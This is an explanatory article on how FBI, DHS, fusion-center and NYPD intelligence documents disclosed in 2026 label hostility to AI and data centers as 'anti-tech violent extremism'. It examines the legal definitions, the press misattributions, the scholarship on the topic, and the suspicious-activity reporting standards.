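# "Anti-tech violent extremism" as a threat category in FBI, DHS and police intelligence documents

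## The agencies, their threat categories and the documents disclosed in 2026

"Anti-tech violent extremism" is a label that police intelligence analysts in New York have used for violence driven by hostility to technology. The public learned of it on 26 May 2026, when the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and fusion centers, the state and local offices where American agencies pool threat information. In these reports, analysts treat anger at artificial intelligence (AI), and at the data centers that run it, as a possible source of extremism. They had some reason to do so. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*, describes an attack in Indianapolis in which someone fired 13 shots through the door of a city councilman who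 had backed a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers." Klippenstein also cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. If analysts applied a threat label loosely to that opposition, it could cover most of the country, including many millions of people who have broken no law.

### Who writes the documents

Several kinds of agency write these warnings, and they differ considerably in their powers and their ties to the federal government. Press accounts, however, tend to describe the warnings as federal. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, for example, opens with federal law enforcement but a few lines later quotes an assessment by a bureau of the New York City police.

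The FBI is the lead agency for terrorism investigations. It also publishes general assessments of the threat, some jointly with DHS. The main one for this report is the FBI and DHS's *Strategic Intelligence Assessment and Data on Domestic Terrorism* (2022), part of a series that Congress requires by law. The FBI and the Justice Department have since lost more than 15,000 employees between them, according to *Failure to Protect* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee report that is fiercely critical of the Trump administration.

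DHS's intelligence arm, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, posts intelligence officers to fusion centers and gathers information from the rest of the department. It also does open-source research, which means reading public material such as news, blogs and social media. It keeps its own tally of domestic attacks and plots and shares it with the FBI.

Fusion centers developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when investigators concluded that agencies had failed to share what they knew. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, counts 80. States and localities run the centers, while DHS contributes money, personnel and access to federal intelligence. Their staffs include federal, state and local officers, first responders and some representatives of private companies. On a web page from 2016, DHS described the centers as locally owned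 and operated, and as the main conduit between front-line officers and the rest of the homeland security system. It presented their independence from federal partners as a strength, but the Brennan Center argues that DHS has failed to make sure they use federal resources properly. The centers' remit has widened from counterterrorism to any crime or hazard.

Federal intelligence goes down through this network to local police, and a local officer's note can travel up to Washington. Daniel Boguslaw, who reported the WIRED story, described this exchange in a podcast interview, Unruly Subjects' *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*. He recalled that a report about children who had used water bottles to make it look as if they were urinating on their school sign ended up in circulation at DHS. This is one reporter's anecdote, but it illustrates how low the bar for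 an entry can be. Boguslaw also said that the information-sharing networks the FBI and DHS run with private firms let a firm give the agencies its own view of a threat directly.

The centers send out much of their information as intelligence bulletins. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes these as briefings to law enforcement about specific threats, which one center compiles and others then pass on. 404 Media got its documents from a center in New Mexico, but police and analysts in Florida, Wisconsin, Colorado and New Jersey had written them, and the Wisconsin bulletin had also passed through a Florida center. A bulletin is not a criminal charge, and no court has reviewed its contents. An officer who receives one after it has passed through several centers may not know how strong the original evidence was.

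Critics have long argued that the centers stop few real plots and cast suspicion on lawful protesters, according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The Philadelphia police, who house one of the centers, say the assessments are for "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. Both can be true of the same document, since a bulletin that accuses no one may still lead officers to view protesters with suspicion.

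The Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau is a city office within the New York City Police Department, and the city's police commissioner appoints its head. Its range is unusual for a police force. A Council on Foreign Relations biography of Rebecca Weiner, the deputy commissioner in charge, lists counterintelligence, cyber threats, infrastructure protection and geopolitical risk among its duties. According to the NYPD, Weiner was also the first representative of local law enforcement on the National Intelligence Council, a body under the Director of National Intelligence, so the bureau's analysts may well have readers in Washington. But the bureau's use of a term does not mean the federal government has adopted it, and people alarmed about "the feds" and their new category often overlook this.

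The Capitol Police, which protects Congress, set up its Intelligence Services Bureau after the riot of 6 January 2021. In April 2026 the bureau sent police organizations and fusion centers around the country an "intelligence note" it had written on grievances about data centers. Klippenstein quotes the bureau's analysts as conceding that the force was "not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress."

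### Who counts as a domestic violent extremist

The FBI and DHS both define a domestic violent extremist (DVE) as someone based and operating mainly in the United States or its territories who seeks, at least in part, to further political or social goals through unlawful acts of force or violence that endanger human life. The definition excludes anyone directed or inspired by a foreign terrorist group or other foreign power.

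The two agencies explain that the word "violent" is in the term because advocating a political or social position does not make anyone a violent extremist. Neither does activism, strong rhetoric or what they call a "generalized philosophic embrace of violent tactics," all of which the Constitution may protect. Under this wording, a person who writes that every data center deserves to burn is not a DVE, but a person who sets fire to an occupied one to stop its expansion is a DVE.

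The caveat determines who counts as a DVE, but not what an analyst may cite when estimating how likely DVEs are to attack something. An analyst can therefore write that DVEs are probably interested in data centers without having identified a single DVE who is. The Philadelphia bulletin, discussed in detail in a later section, makes this kind of forecast. It acknowledges a lack of specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area.

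Behind the agencies' term stands a statute. Under 18 U.S.C. 2331(5), the provision that the FBI works from, domestic terrorism means activities that meet three conditions together:

- They involve acts that are dangerous to human life and that violate federal or state criminal law.
- They appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect the conduct of a government by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
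- They take place primarily within the territorial jurisdiction of the United States.

DHS uses a different law, the Homeland Security Act of 2002, under which a crime can count as terrorism without endangering anyone's life if it is "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure or key resources." This difference matters for data centers. If someone wrecked the cooling system of an empty server hall to frighten a county board into refusing permits, and nobody was at risk, the act would fall outside the FBI's statute. It could still meet DHS's definition if the building counts as critical infrastructure.

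For its records, the FBI defines an incident as an ideologically driven criminal act, including threats or violence against specific victims, committed to further a domestic political or social goal. Unlike the statute, this working definition does not mention danger to life. State and local police are not required to report such incidents to the FBI, so the national count misses some of the cases they handle themselves.

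Neither law creates a crime called domestic terrorism. The FBI and DHS state that both provisions are definitions, not federal charging statutes. The NYCLU, New York's civil liberties union, makes the same point in a commentary on NSPM-7, President Trump's September 2025 memorandum on political violence. Prosecutors therefore charge the underlying conduct, such as arson, explosives or weapons offenses. An appendix to *Domestic Terrorism*, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, covers the range of charges in such cases. The example closest to the subject is Seth Pendley, whom police arrested in 2021. He was charged with attempting to blow up a data center in Virginia, and sending him to federal prison did not require a terrorism statute.

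Nobody can go to prison for "anti-tech violent extremism" as such, but a label like this can matter much earlier, when agencies decide what to watch, whom to brief and how many officers to send.

Congress had not changed either set of definitions since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's short guide *HSA@20 Episode Companion*. The federal government keeps an official list of foreign terrorist groups but not of domestic ones. The Congressional Research Service observed in December 2023 that the lack of official labels makes it difficult to classify any group or movement as a domestic terrorism threat. It also warned that the data on incidents, investigations and arrests are limited. Analysts who want to describe a threat from a movement have to rely on categories of motive instead.

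### The federal categories

Since 2019 the federal government has sorted domestic terrorism into five such categories. As the FBI and DHS set them out in October 2022, they are:

1. Racially or ethnically motivated violent extremism, which derives from bias, often about race. The agencies put believers in white superiority here and, as a separate set, people who cite racism or injustice in American society, a separate Black homeland or violent readings of religious teachings.
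2. Anti-government or anti-authority violent extremism, which includes anarchists, militias and "sovereign citizens," who reject the government's authority over them. Opposition to perceived economic, social or racial hierarchies also belongs here, as does anger at government overreach or negligence.
3. Animal rights or environmental violent extremism, on behalf of animals or against the perceived exploitation or destruction of natural resources.
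4. Abortion-related violent extremism, on either side of that dispute.
5. All other domestic terrorism threats, a residual class for agendas that the first four do not capture on their own, including mixtures of personal grievance, political concern and conspiracy theory.

The agencies' list of threat categories does not include technology, and an attack on a data center could fit several of the existing categories, depending on the attacker's motive. An attacker who resented the facility's use of river water would fit the third category. One who saw the facility as an instrument of corporate power might be classed as an anarchist under the second. Someone who had lost his job to software and built a worldview around the loss would fit the fifth. The agencies acknowledge that motives vary and sometimes come from a blend of ideologies. Their categories are built around motive, whereas "anti-tech"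 classifies attackers by their target or by what they hate, so it overlaps with several of them.

The category definitions are also looser than the definition of a DVE. Each of the five covers the "potentially unlawful use or threat of force or violence," while a DVE seeks to act through violence that is unlawful and dangerous to life. The looser wording has an obvious justification, since analysts want to warn about attacks before they happen. It also means that an analyst who makes a forecast from a person's views relies heavily on the word "potentially."

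According to the same report, the FBI and DHS counted four deadly domestic terrorism attacks in 2020, which killed four people, and at least four in 2021, which killed 13. Racially motivated extremists carried out two of the 2021 attacks, and people with mixed or personalized ideologies carried out the other two. The beliefs of this second group did not fit neatly into one category, which is a reason not to read too much into any category.

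A newer term, "nihilistic violent extremism," has come into use for people who are hard to sort in this way. The Intercept attributes the term to the FBI and says it covers a dark online subculture. It reports that the Philadelphia analysts wrote that members had agitated online against data centers. The term is not on the 2022 list, and its attribution to the FBI is The Intercept's, so it carries less weight than the five categories, which the agencies defined in their own words. It also fits poorly with the official definition of a DVE, which depends on political or social goals, because a nihilist in the ordinary sense has no such goals.

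### The disclosures, from May to August 2026

WIRED's article of 26 May came first and drew on by far the largest body of material. Boguslaw has said he went looking for the material after noticing that researchers who study extremism for nonprofit groups had begun writing about anti-technology extremism and reviving the example of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber." He reasoned that government officials rely on such researchers to pick up signals, so they were probably discussing the same subject.

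It is unclear how Boguslaw got the pages. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* calls them leaks, while Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* uses only the neutral word "obtained." In the podcast interview, Boguslaw spoke of documents he had "received," and he mentioned confidential sources when discussing companies' contacts with the agencies. He did not say whether an insider gave him the 1,000 pages or an agency released them under a public records law. His host praised him for gathering documents "slowly, painstakingly, expensively," which sounds more like records requests than a leak, but this is weak evidence.

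Two days later, on 28 May, Klippenstein published his article on the Capitol Police note. He credited Boguslaw with supplying the document, so the first two disclosures go back to the same reporter.

On 1 June, The Intercept reported on the Philadelphia bulletin, which it had found in a larger cache of fusion-center documents. The bulletin appears to date from 4 December 2025, almost six months before the WIRED article, so at least one center was writing about opponents of data centers before the subject reached the national press. The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) a day after The Intercept's report. The Inquirer could not independently verify the bulletin. A police spokesman declined to discuss it but defended the center's work in general terms, and he did not call the bulletin a fake in the remarks that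 the two outlets printed.

On 7 July The Intercept (2026) reported on what fusion centers had written about antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement. In the autumn of 2025 President Trump had issued an executive order that purported to designate antifa a domestic terrorist group, though many critics called the order legally baseless. About a month later an intelligence unit in the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office sent out a confidential bulletin on antifa whose sources included right-wing social media accounts. The bulletin shows how a local center can follow a political announcement from Washington, even one of doubtful legal force, though it does not concern data centers.

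The August disclosure, from 404 Media, also covers a neighboring subject: opponents of Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read license plates, and in particular DeFlock, a project that maps those cameras. People had destroyed cameras in a few dozen incidents, according to 404 Media. Analysts wrote about this vandalism and DeFlock's public meetings in the same bulletins. Boguslaw had published earlier bulletins on the movement, but 404 Media obtained its own through public records requests, so the origin of these documents, at least, is clear. They are evidence of how fusion centers handle opposition to a technology, but they relate only indirectly to AI.

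Only some of this material is public. 404 Media embedded its four bulletins in its article, which makes them the easiest to check. The Intercept published the Philadelphia document, a 13-page bulletin that includes an assessment of data centers about three pages long. The section after that assessment seems to come from an office in Oregon. Klippenstein's article quotes the Capitol Police note directly, including the passages that undercut the note's warning. Much less of the WIRED documents is available. The New American's *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads*, an article in a conservative magazine, mentions that Boguslaw posted screenshots of some of them on his Substack newsletter. Most other coverage, including the articles in Gizmodo, Computing and Tom's Hardware, summarizes WIRED's reporting and so does not independently corroborate it.

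## What the label covers and who uses it

The phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" entered public debate through one sentence in a report by New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. In that sentence, which Gizmodo reprinted, the bureau's analysts warn that AI may create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, which may in turn fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity," especially in big cities such as New York. Several other outlets reprinted the sentence, but none included a definition of the term. The report remains unpublished, so it may contain a definition that no journalist has quoted.

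Readers therefore have to work out the meaning from the words. "Violent" should exclude people who only talk, and "anti-tech" should exclude people who are violent for other reasons. That leaves violence driven by hostility to technology, a workable but imprecise definition. The bureau may or may not count damage to an empty building as violence. "Tech" could mean all of modern industry, AI, or one company's plan for one field. Someone who attacks a transformer because he is furious about his electricity bill may have nothing against technology.

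### Whether the FBI has adopted the category

Nobody has produced an FBI or DHS document that uses the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism." WIRED found it in no public report on domestic extremism from either agency, according to Gizmodo. Daniel Boguslaw, who read unpublished reports, told the journalist Chris Hedges in an interview that they use terms like "anti-technology extremism." He said he was also beginning to see "anti-surveillance extremism" used for people involved in the response to Flock's license-plate cameras. He did not tell Hedges which agencies used these terms, so a federal analyst may well have used one of them in an internal paper.

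Even that would fall far short of formal adoption. The five official categories have written definitions, and the FBI and DHS use them in their reports to Congress. "Anti-tech violent extremism" has no such status, as far as anyone has shown, and is currently a city police bureau's term.

Much of the press coverage went further than this. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* makes the boldest claim, which is wrong because the federal statute requires acts dangerous to human life, and criticism is not such an act. The warning it quotes about protests and unrest comes from the New York police. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) is more careful, but it also attributes the label to federal agencies and cites the same New York police warning as support. The mistake is easy to make because WIRED's collection held federal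 and local documents together, and writers working from someone else's summary can lose track of which agency wrote what.

The FBI has neither confirmed nor denied that it uses the category. It told Gizmodo by email that it investigates people who carry out or plan violence and other crimes, where the conduct "constitutes a federal crime or poses a threat to national security," and that it had no further comment. According to Computing, WIRED received the same statement, so it was probably a stock reply. DHS and the New York bureau had not answered Gizmodo by publication.

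The FBI's statement gives critics of AI only limited reassurance, because it describes whom the FBI investigates, and most of the disclosed documents are intelligence products, which analysts can write and circulate without opening an investigation. The phrase "threat to national security" is also open to much wider interpretation than "federal crime." Still, the FBI unsurprisingly did not defend the idea that hostility to technology is in itself a reason to investigate someone.

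The notice for the House Homeland Security Committee's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* hearing on 18 November 2026 lists two witnesses, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and FBI deputy director Christopher Raia. According to IBTimes UK's *Kash Patel Faces Losing His Third FBI Deputy*, which draws on other outlets' accounts, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Raia to name three domestic terrorism organizations. Raia named two, antifa and 764, an online network associated with the coercion and abuse of minors. When Thompson asked for a right-wing example, Raia declined and said that the FBI dealt with the people in organizations, not with the organizations. Thompson pointed out that Raia had just named antifa, and Raia acknowledged that he had done so because President Trump had designated it.

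Anti-tech extremism did not come up in that exchange. This is only weak evidence of the FBI's view, because Thompson asked for organizations, and nobody claims anti-tech extremism is one. Raia's answer would also have left out racially motivated extremism, which the FBI has treated as a leading threat for years. His spoken reply under hostile questioning is a poor guide to what the FBI's analysts are working on, but it does not support the claim that the FBI has made opponents of AI a headline priority.

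Earlier testimony suggests that the list of top threats depends a good deal on who is in office. Written testimony from 2021, posted by House Oversight Democrats, lists racially or ethnically motivated extremists and anti-government or anti-authority extremists as the top domestic threats. At the annual threats hearing in December 2025, an FBI official named Glasheen called antifa the biggest domestic threat, but he could say little about its size beyond calling it "very fluid," according to KSL's *FBI official calls antifa biggest US threat but provides few details*. None of these lists includes technology. But since antifa could rise to the top between 2021 and 2025, a category's absence one year is weak evidence that it will be absent the next.

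### The New York forecast, step by step

The New York sentence contains four linked predictions: the spread of AI creates a chaotic atmosphere, the chaos leads to large protests, the protests turn into civil unrest, and the unrest leads to extremist violence. The evidence for these steps varies a lot.

AI is clearly spreading, but the "chaotic atmosphere" is much harder to assess because the bureau's analysts do not explain the phrase in the quoted passage. Computing lists public fears about unemployment, misinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power among technology companies, and the analysts could have meant any or all of these. It will be difficult to decide after five years whether this part of the forecast came true.

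The prediction of protests has the best support. Computing reports that hundreds of local organizations have opposed data centers, and that police have reportedly arrested people during protests at public meetings in several states, including California and New Jersey. SOFX cites an NBC News survey in which 46 percent of registered voters held negative views of AI. However, most of these disputes concern particular sites, and many take place in hearing rooms. In one case Tom's Hardware mentions, police arrested someone who had spoken a few seconds past the time limit. The opposition could quite possibly grow into mass demonstrations in large cities, but that is still a forecast.

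Very little evidence supports the forecast of protest turning into unrest. Neither Gizmodo nor any of the other outlets that quote the sentence mentions a protest against AI that became a riot. An arrest at a council meeting is not unrest, and sometimes it results more from the chair's impatience than from the crowd's behavior.

Violence against the AI industry and its supporters has already happened. In April 2026 someone shot at the Indianapolis councilman's house, and a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The bureau's sentence puts extremist violence at the end of a sequence that runs through mass protest, but neither attack grew out of a demonstration, as far as anyone has reported. If the danger comes mainly from individuals who act alone, the size of the crowds may not predict it well, and watching the crowds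 may be a poor way to find the attackers.

Uncertainty builds up quickly in a chain like this. If, for illustration, each of the four links has a 50 percent chance of holding once the one before it has held, the whole chain has about a 6 percent chance. If each link has an 80 percent chance, the figure rises to about 41 percent. The bureau's analysts gave no numbers and used the word "may," which is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Philadelphia's analysts made a stronger claim, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that domestic violent extremists "will likely escalate their targeting of AI data centers." Under the standards for federal intelligence agencies, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Local centers do not have to follow that scale, but federal readers are used to it and may read the word that way.

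The bureau's sentence places lawful protest on a path that ends in terrorism. An officer who takes that sequence seriously has a reason to treat a big, peaceful march against AI as an early stage of something worse. The sentence does use "may" twice, and it doesn't call for a crackdown. Police forces also have to plan for things that will probably never happen, and few people would object if the sentence only led the city to review its plans for large crowds.

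### The Zizians and "paranoid views"

According to Gizmodo, the New York analysts also pointed to the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly leads a small group known for its extreme beliefs about AI. Outsiders call the group the Zizians, and investigators have linked it to several killings. It grew out of the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area, a loose circle of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

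In January 2025, a landlord was stabbed to death in Vallejo, California, and a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont within three days of each other. California prosecutors charged one associate of the group with the landlord's murder, and by August 2025 federal prosecutors had charged another with the agent's murder. Maryland police arrested LaSota and two others in February 2025 after a resident complained about people camping on his land. The charges concerned trespassing, obstruction and firearms, and in June 2025 a federal grand jury added a charge against LaSota of possessing firearms as a fugitive. None of these charges was for murder, but press summaries that mention LaSota's trial alongside the group's alleged murders can easily suggest otherwise.

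The Zizians are an odd example of anti-tech violence. One victim was a landlord in a dispute with his tenants, and the other was a federal officer at a traffic stop. Neither worked on AI, and neither killing damaged a technology company or a data center. Members of the group held unusual beliefs about AI, but also about many other things, including animals, morality and the structure of the mind. An analyst would need some evidence that hostility to technology motivated the killings to call them anti-tech violence, and the choice of victims suggests a different motive. It is more defensible to cite the group as an example of how people preoccupied with catastrophe can end up isolated, armed and dangerous, though that has more to do with small, closed groups than with technology.

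According to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, the bureau is also watching people outside the group with what it describes as paranoid views of AI, and it sees LaSota's followers as a possible inspiration for others. The site misspells LaSota's name, so its exact wording deserves some caution. But if the account is roughly right, "paranoid" is a bad word for an analyst to rely on, because it describes a state of mind and implies that the fear is groundless.

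Many people who know AI well think fear of it has some basis. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2026, as Gizmodo notes, Pope Leo XIV called in his first encyclical for AI to be "disarmed." A list of everyone with alarming opinions about AI would have to include the Pope and Altman, who was the victim of the best-known anti-AI attack. Analysts cannot identify dangerous people by these opinions alone, because so many harmless people share them.

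### How other centers describe the possible attackers

Other documents in the collection also discuss data centers, but in quite different language. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania listed who might target American data centers. The list, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, includes "state-sponsored entities," criminal groups and extremists, "such as homegrown violent extremists or environmental extremists." The center is probably the one in Pittsburgh that appears in Atlas of Surveillance's *Western Pennsylvania All Hazards Fusion Center*, though the press accounts do not name it.

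The people on this list have little in common apart from their interest in the target. In federal usage, a "homegrown violent extremist" is someone in the United States whom a foreign terrorist group has inspired, so the definition of a domestic violent extremist excludes such people. "Environmental extremists" resembles one of the five official categories, although the center left out the word "violent." Some of the others on the list are not opposed to technology. The center's analysts wrote that attackers might use data centers to mine cryptocurrency or work through front companies to access American data. Thieves who hijack servers for mining need them to keep running, and a foreign intelligence service would want them intact at least while it copied their data.

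The Pennsylvania list is an ordinary inventory of threats to an expensive facility. It makes sense for someone who has to protect a building, because guards have to keep out spies, thieves and anarchists alike. It does not describe an anti-tech movement, though some of the coverage could give readers that impression. Tom's Hardware quotes the passage directly after the New York sentence, in a story about agencies that lump many ideologies and concerns into one category. That is a reasonable criticism of the collection as a whole, but the Pennsylvania analysts did not use the New York label in the lines that Tom's Hardware quotes.

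The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, which covers one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, wrote about anti-government extremists. This is close to one of the official categories, and the center's analysts apparently saw no need for a new one. Press accounts differ on whether the center described planning that had happened or planning that could happen. SOFX reports that such extremists "have conducted pre-operational planning" against data centers and other critical infrastructure, while Computing reports that they "may conduct" surveillance or planning of this kind. Without the center's own sentence, it is safer to rely on the weaker version.

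The Philadelphia analysts used the general term "domestic violent extremists." Of the four offices that looked at roughly the same problem, only the one in New York is known to have used "anti-tech." Boguslaw's account suggests that similar terms appear elsewhere in the 1,000 pages. He told Hedges that the new categories could cover anyone from a rowdy student at a protest to a retiree who speaks against a data center at a council meeting. His view deserves weight because he has read the documents, but it is a judgment about how agencies might use these terms. The passages that other outlets have quoted do not show an analyst calling such a person an anti-tech extremist.

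Hedges suggested to Boguslaw that the real target was anyone who identifies with the left. Boguslaw partly agreed but thought the target was broader, because right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, are also strongly suspicious of technology. The polling supports him, since the majority against local data centers is so large that it must include people from both parties.

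### Hostility to technology as an ideology

Scholars had described something like the New York category before the documents came out. The fullest account comes from Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath. In a summary of his book *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) defines anti-technology extremism as an ideological current, not a movement, whose followers believe that modern technology is an existential threat and that violence is justified to resist or dismantle it.

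Lubrano identifies three kinds of fear in the history of resistance to machines. People have feared for their livelihoods, for their connection to each other and to nature, and for the survival of humanity. Most people with these fears are not extremists. In his account, extremists have given up on regulating or reforming technology and want to use force to eradicate it and the industrial society that depends on it.

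He then describes four elements of their thinking:

- They see technology as a single "megamachine" that has absorbed human beings, so that no part of it can be fixed separately.
- They want to preserve something they regard as natural or human, such as freedom, wilderness or, for some, an imagined racial past.
- They expect an apocalypse that will sweep the present order away.
- They try to hasten the collapse through attacks by individuals or small cells without leaders.

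These elements attract people who would otherwise be enemies. Insurrectionary anarchists think that a technological elite is building a "prison-society," and they mostly attack property. Eco-extremists see themselves as agents of nature and favor indiscriminate violence. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts the bond between a race and its land, and they have adopted the far right's preference for mass murder. The federal scheme would probably put these groups in three different categories.

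The best argument for a separate label is that if analysts spread similar attacks over several categories, they may miss a pattern, and potential victims may not learn that they are at risk. Lubrano argues in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that researchers and officials have often misclassified anti-technology attacks, and that nobody has built a comprehensive global database of them. Even Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs because he wanted to bring down industrial society, is often recorded as an environmentalist.

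However, the concept is easy to apply too broadly. Lubrano himself lists the Indianapolis shooting among recent incidents related to anti-technology extremism. The main public clue to the motive is a note that read "No data centers," which someone could write without having a theory of a megamachine or wanting civilization to collapse. The shooter may turn out to hold such views, but based on the note alone, the shooting looks at least as much like a violent dispute over a building project.

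Lubrano is much firmer on the difference between extremism and criticism. He writes that fears about jobs, the environment, loss of control and even existential risk from AI are genuine concerns, and that people who campaign for regulation should not be treated as extremists. He warns that repression might push some of them toward violence, which is plausible, though he does not measure the effect. He considers the extremists a fringe and thinks proportionate police and intelligence work is enough to contain them.

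An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the same distinction to named groups. It treats Pause AI and Stop AI, which campaign against the development of advanced AI, as expressions of public concern, not extremism. Anti-Tech Revolution is harder to classify because it wants to dismantle the entire technological system, but by legal and non-violent means. Whether the New York label covers the group depends on whether "anti-tech" or "violent" is the more important part. The FBI and DHS definition of a domestic violent extremist would exclude it.

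### Four test cases

The table applies these definitions to particular people to show how they differ. No official definition of the New York label is available, so the table uses the label's ordinary meaning.

| Person | New York label | Lubrano's account | Federal definition of a DVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arsonist who burns a data center | Yes, if hostility to technology is the motive | Only if the arsonist rejects the technological system and has given up on reform | Yes, if the motive is political or social and the fire endangers life |
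| A safety researcher who fears a catastrophe | No | No | No |
| A resident worried about water | No | No | No |
| A trespasser at a data center | No, on the act alone | No, on the act alone | No, on the act alone |

Whether the label fits an arsonist depends a lot on his motive. Suppose a man lives next to the site and sets fire to its cooling equipment because the noise has kept him from sleeping properly for a year. He likes his phone and has no opinion about industrial society. Lubrano's account would exclude him, and it would be strange to put him in the same category as Kaczynski. The New York label might include him, depending on whether hatred of one noisy facility counts as hostility to technology. The classification makes little difference to his prosecution, since he is guilty of arson either way, but it matters a lot to his neighbors. If analysts record the fire as anti-tech extremism,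 everyone else who complained about the noise appears to share a grievance with an extremist.

Like the people Lubrano studies, the safety researcher believes that technology could end humanity, but she differs from them on almost everything else. She probably thinks that some AI systems are safe and others are not, so she does not see technology as one indivisible machine. She writes papers and talks to legislators because she believes that reform can work. An AI company may well pay her salary. All three definitions exclude her, but the New York bureau's reported concern about "paranoid views" could cover her, since an officer with no background in the subject may find it hard to tell her forecasts from LaSota's. What she proposes to do about the danger would be a better test than how afraid she is.

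The resident who tells a county meeting that a data center will drain the local aquifer has the clearest claim to be left alone. Her worry is an ordinary political one about land and water, and she would probably feel the same about a bottling plant. Lubrano says that much of the opposition to data centers is of this kind. None of the definitions covers her, but she can still appear in the documents as background to a threat, without anyone accusing her of being one. The New York forecast includes protests she might join as a stage, and the Philadelphia bulletin, according to the Inquirer, noted environmental and economic criticism of data centers alongside posts about burning them down.

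The trespasser is the most difficult of the four for a police officer. A man who climbs a fence at night and walks around the generators may be an activist who wants to film diesel exhaust, a teenager on a dare, or someone who plans to come back with gasoline. In each case he has broken the law without violence, and nobody at the fence can see his intention. The Maryland arrests began with a trespassing complaint and led police to people whom investigators had connected to killings in other states, so officers have some reason to take minor offenses seriously. But most trespassers are not Zizians, and the label does not help an officer tell them apart. The officer has to rely on what the man was doing, what he was carrying and what he had looked at before he climbed over.

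## Photography, observation and other "suspicious activities" near data centers

The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center named five kinds of suspicious activity in its document on data centers: expressed or implied threats, observation, photography, testing of security and attempted intrusion. This account comes from press articles that appear to be based on WIRED's reporting, and none of them reproduces the center's own page.

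Photography drew the most attention. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) included the line "Taking photos of a data center? You might be an extremist." The article's summary also ties the list to "anti-tech violent extremism." Analysts probably came up with neither a new ideology nor a new set of warning signs, although the summary implies they did both.

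None of these articles quotes the Northern Virginia document as using the New York bureau's label. Its analysts apparently wrote about anti-government or anti-authority violent extremists instead. Cook reports in *DC EXECUTIVE WATCH*, a column for Texas Metro News, that the analysts called such people a growing threat to "Data Center Alley," the local cluster of server farms. She also claims that this federal category now includes anti-tech extremists, but she cites no source, and the FBI and DHS definition from 2022 does not mention technology. Android Authority similarly misattributes the words "adversarial actors" to the photography list, whereas Tom's Hardware quotes them from the western Pennsylvania center. The full Northern Virginia document may use the New York label, but the evidence so far suggests that the press made the connection.

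All five warning signs also match, almost word for word, older categories in the national standard for suspicious activity reports (SARs), which police write when they see behavior that may point to planning for terrorism or another crime. The Nationwide SAR Initiative's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Indicators and Examples*, an official summary sheet, lists sixteen categories and separates crimes from activities that may be lawful.

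| Northern Virginia item | Class in the national standard | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed or implied threat | Crime | Threatening a crime that would kill or injure someone, or damage a facility |
| Attempted intrusion | Crime | Entering a restricted area without authority, trying to, or impersonating staff |
| Testing of security | Needs added information | Deliberate challenges to people or systems that reveal a site's defenses |
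| Photography | Needs added information | Taking pictures of people or facilities in an "unusual or surreptitious manner" |
| Observation | Needs added information | Unusual or prolonged interest in a facility, beyond that of a tourist or a professional |

The Northern Virginia analysts seem to have copied part of a general checklist. Nextgov's *ODNI releases standards for suspicious-activity reporting* (2008) shows that the first version, from January 2008, already included photography of facilities. That was long before the disputes over AI data centers, which counts against the idea that analysts invented the list to catch critics of AI.

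The checklist may work less well at a data center than at the sites it was written for. Few members of the public have a reason to photograph chemical tanks, but a data center in a zoning dispute may attract hundreds of people with cameras. The building's opponents have more reason than most to photograph it.

### The "reasonably indicative" test

The standard comes from the Program Manager for the Information Sharing Environment, a federal office that Congress created in 2004 to get agencies to share terrorism information. Version 1.5.5, from February 2015, is the current text in the litigation discussed below. ACLU's *Excerpts of Record* (2017) reproduces it from a court file. Under its terms, version 1.5.5 stays in effect until officials replace or cancel it.

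The standard defines suspicious activity as observed behavior "reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning associated with terrorism or other criminal activity." The 2008 version covered behavior that "may be indicative" of such planning. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to that wording and suggested "reasonably indicative." Officials adopted the phrase in 2009, but not the stricter test the ACLU had recommended for some information. ACLU lawyers later represented the people who sued over the standard, including the wording the ACLU had suggested.

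The standard used the phrase "reasonably indicative" for six years without defining it. Analysts asked for a definition, and the 2015 version included one. Behavior is reasonably indicative if the circumstances create, in the mind of a reasonable observer, "an articulable concern that the behavior may indicate pre-operational planning." If the observer is a police officer, the officer's training and experience also count.

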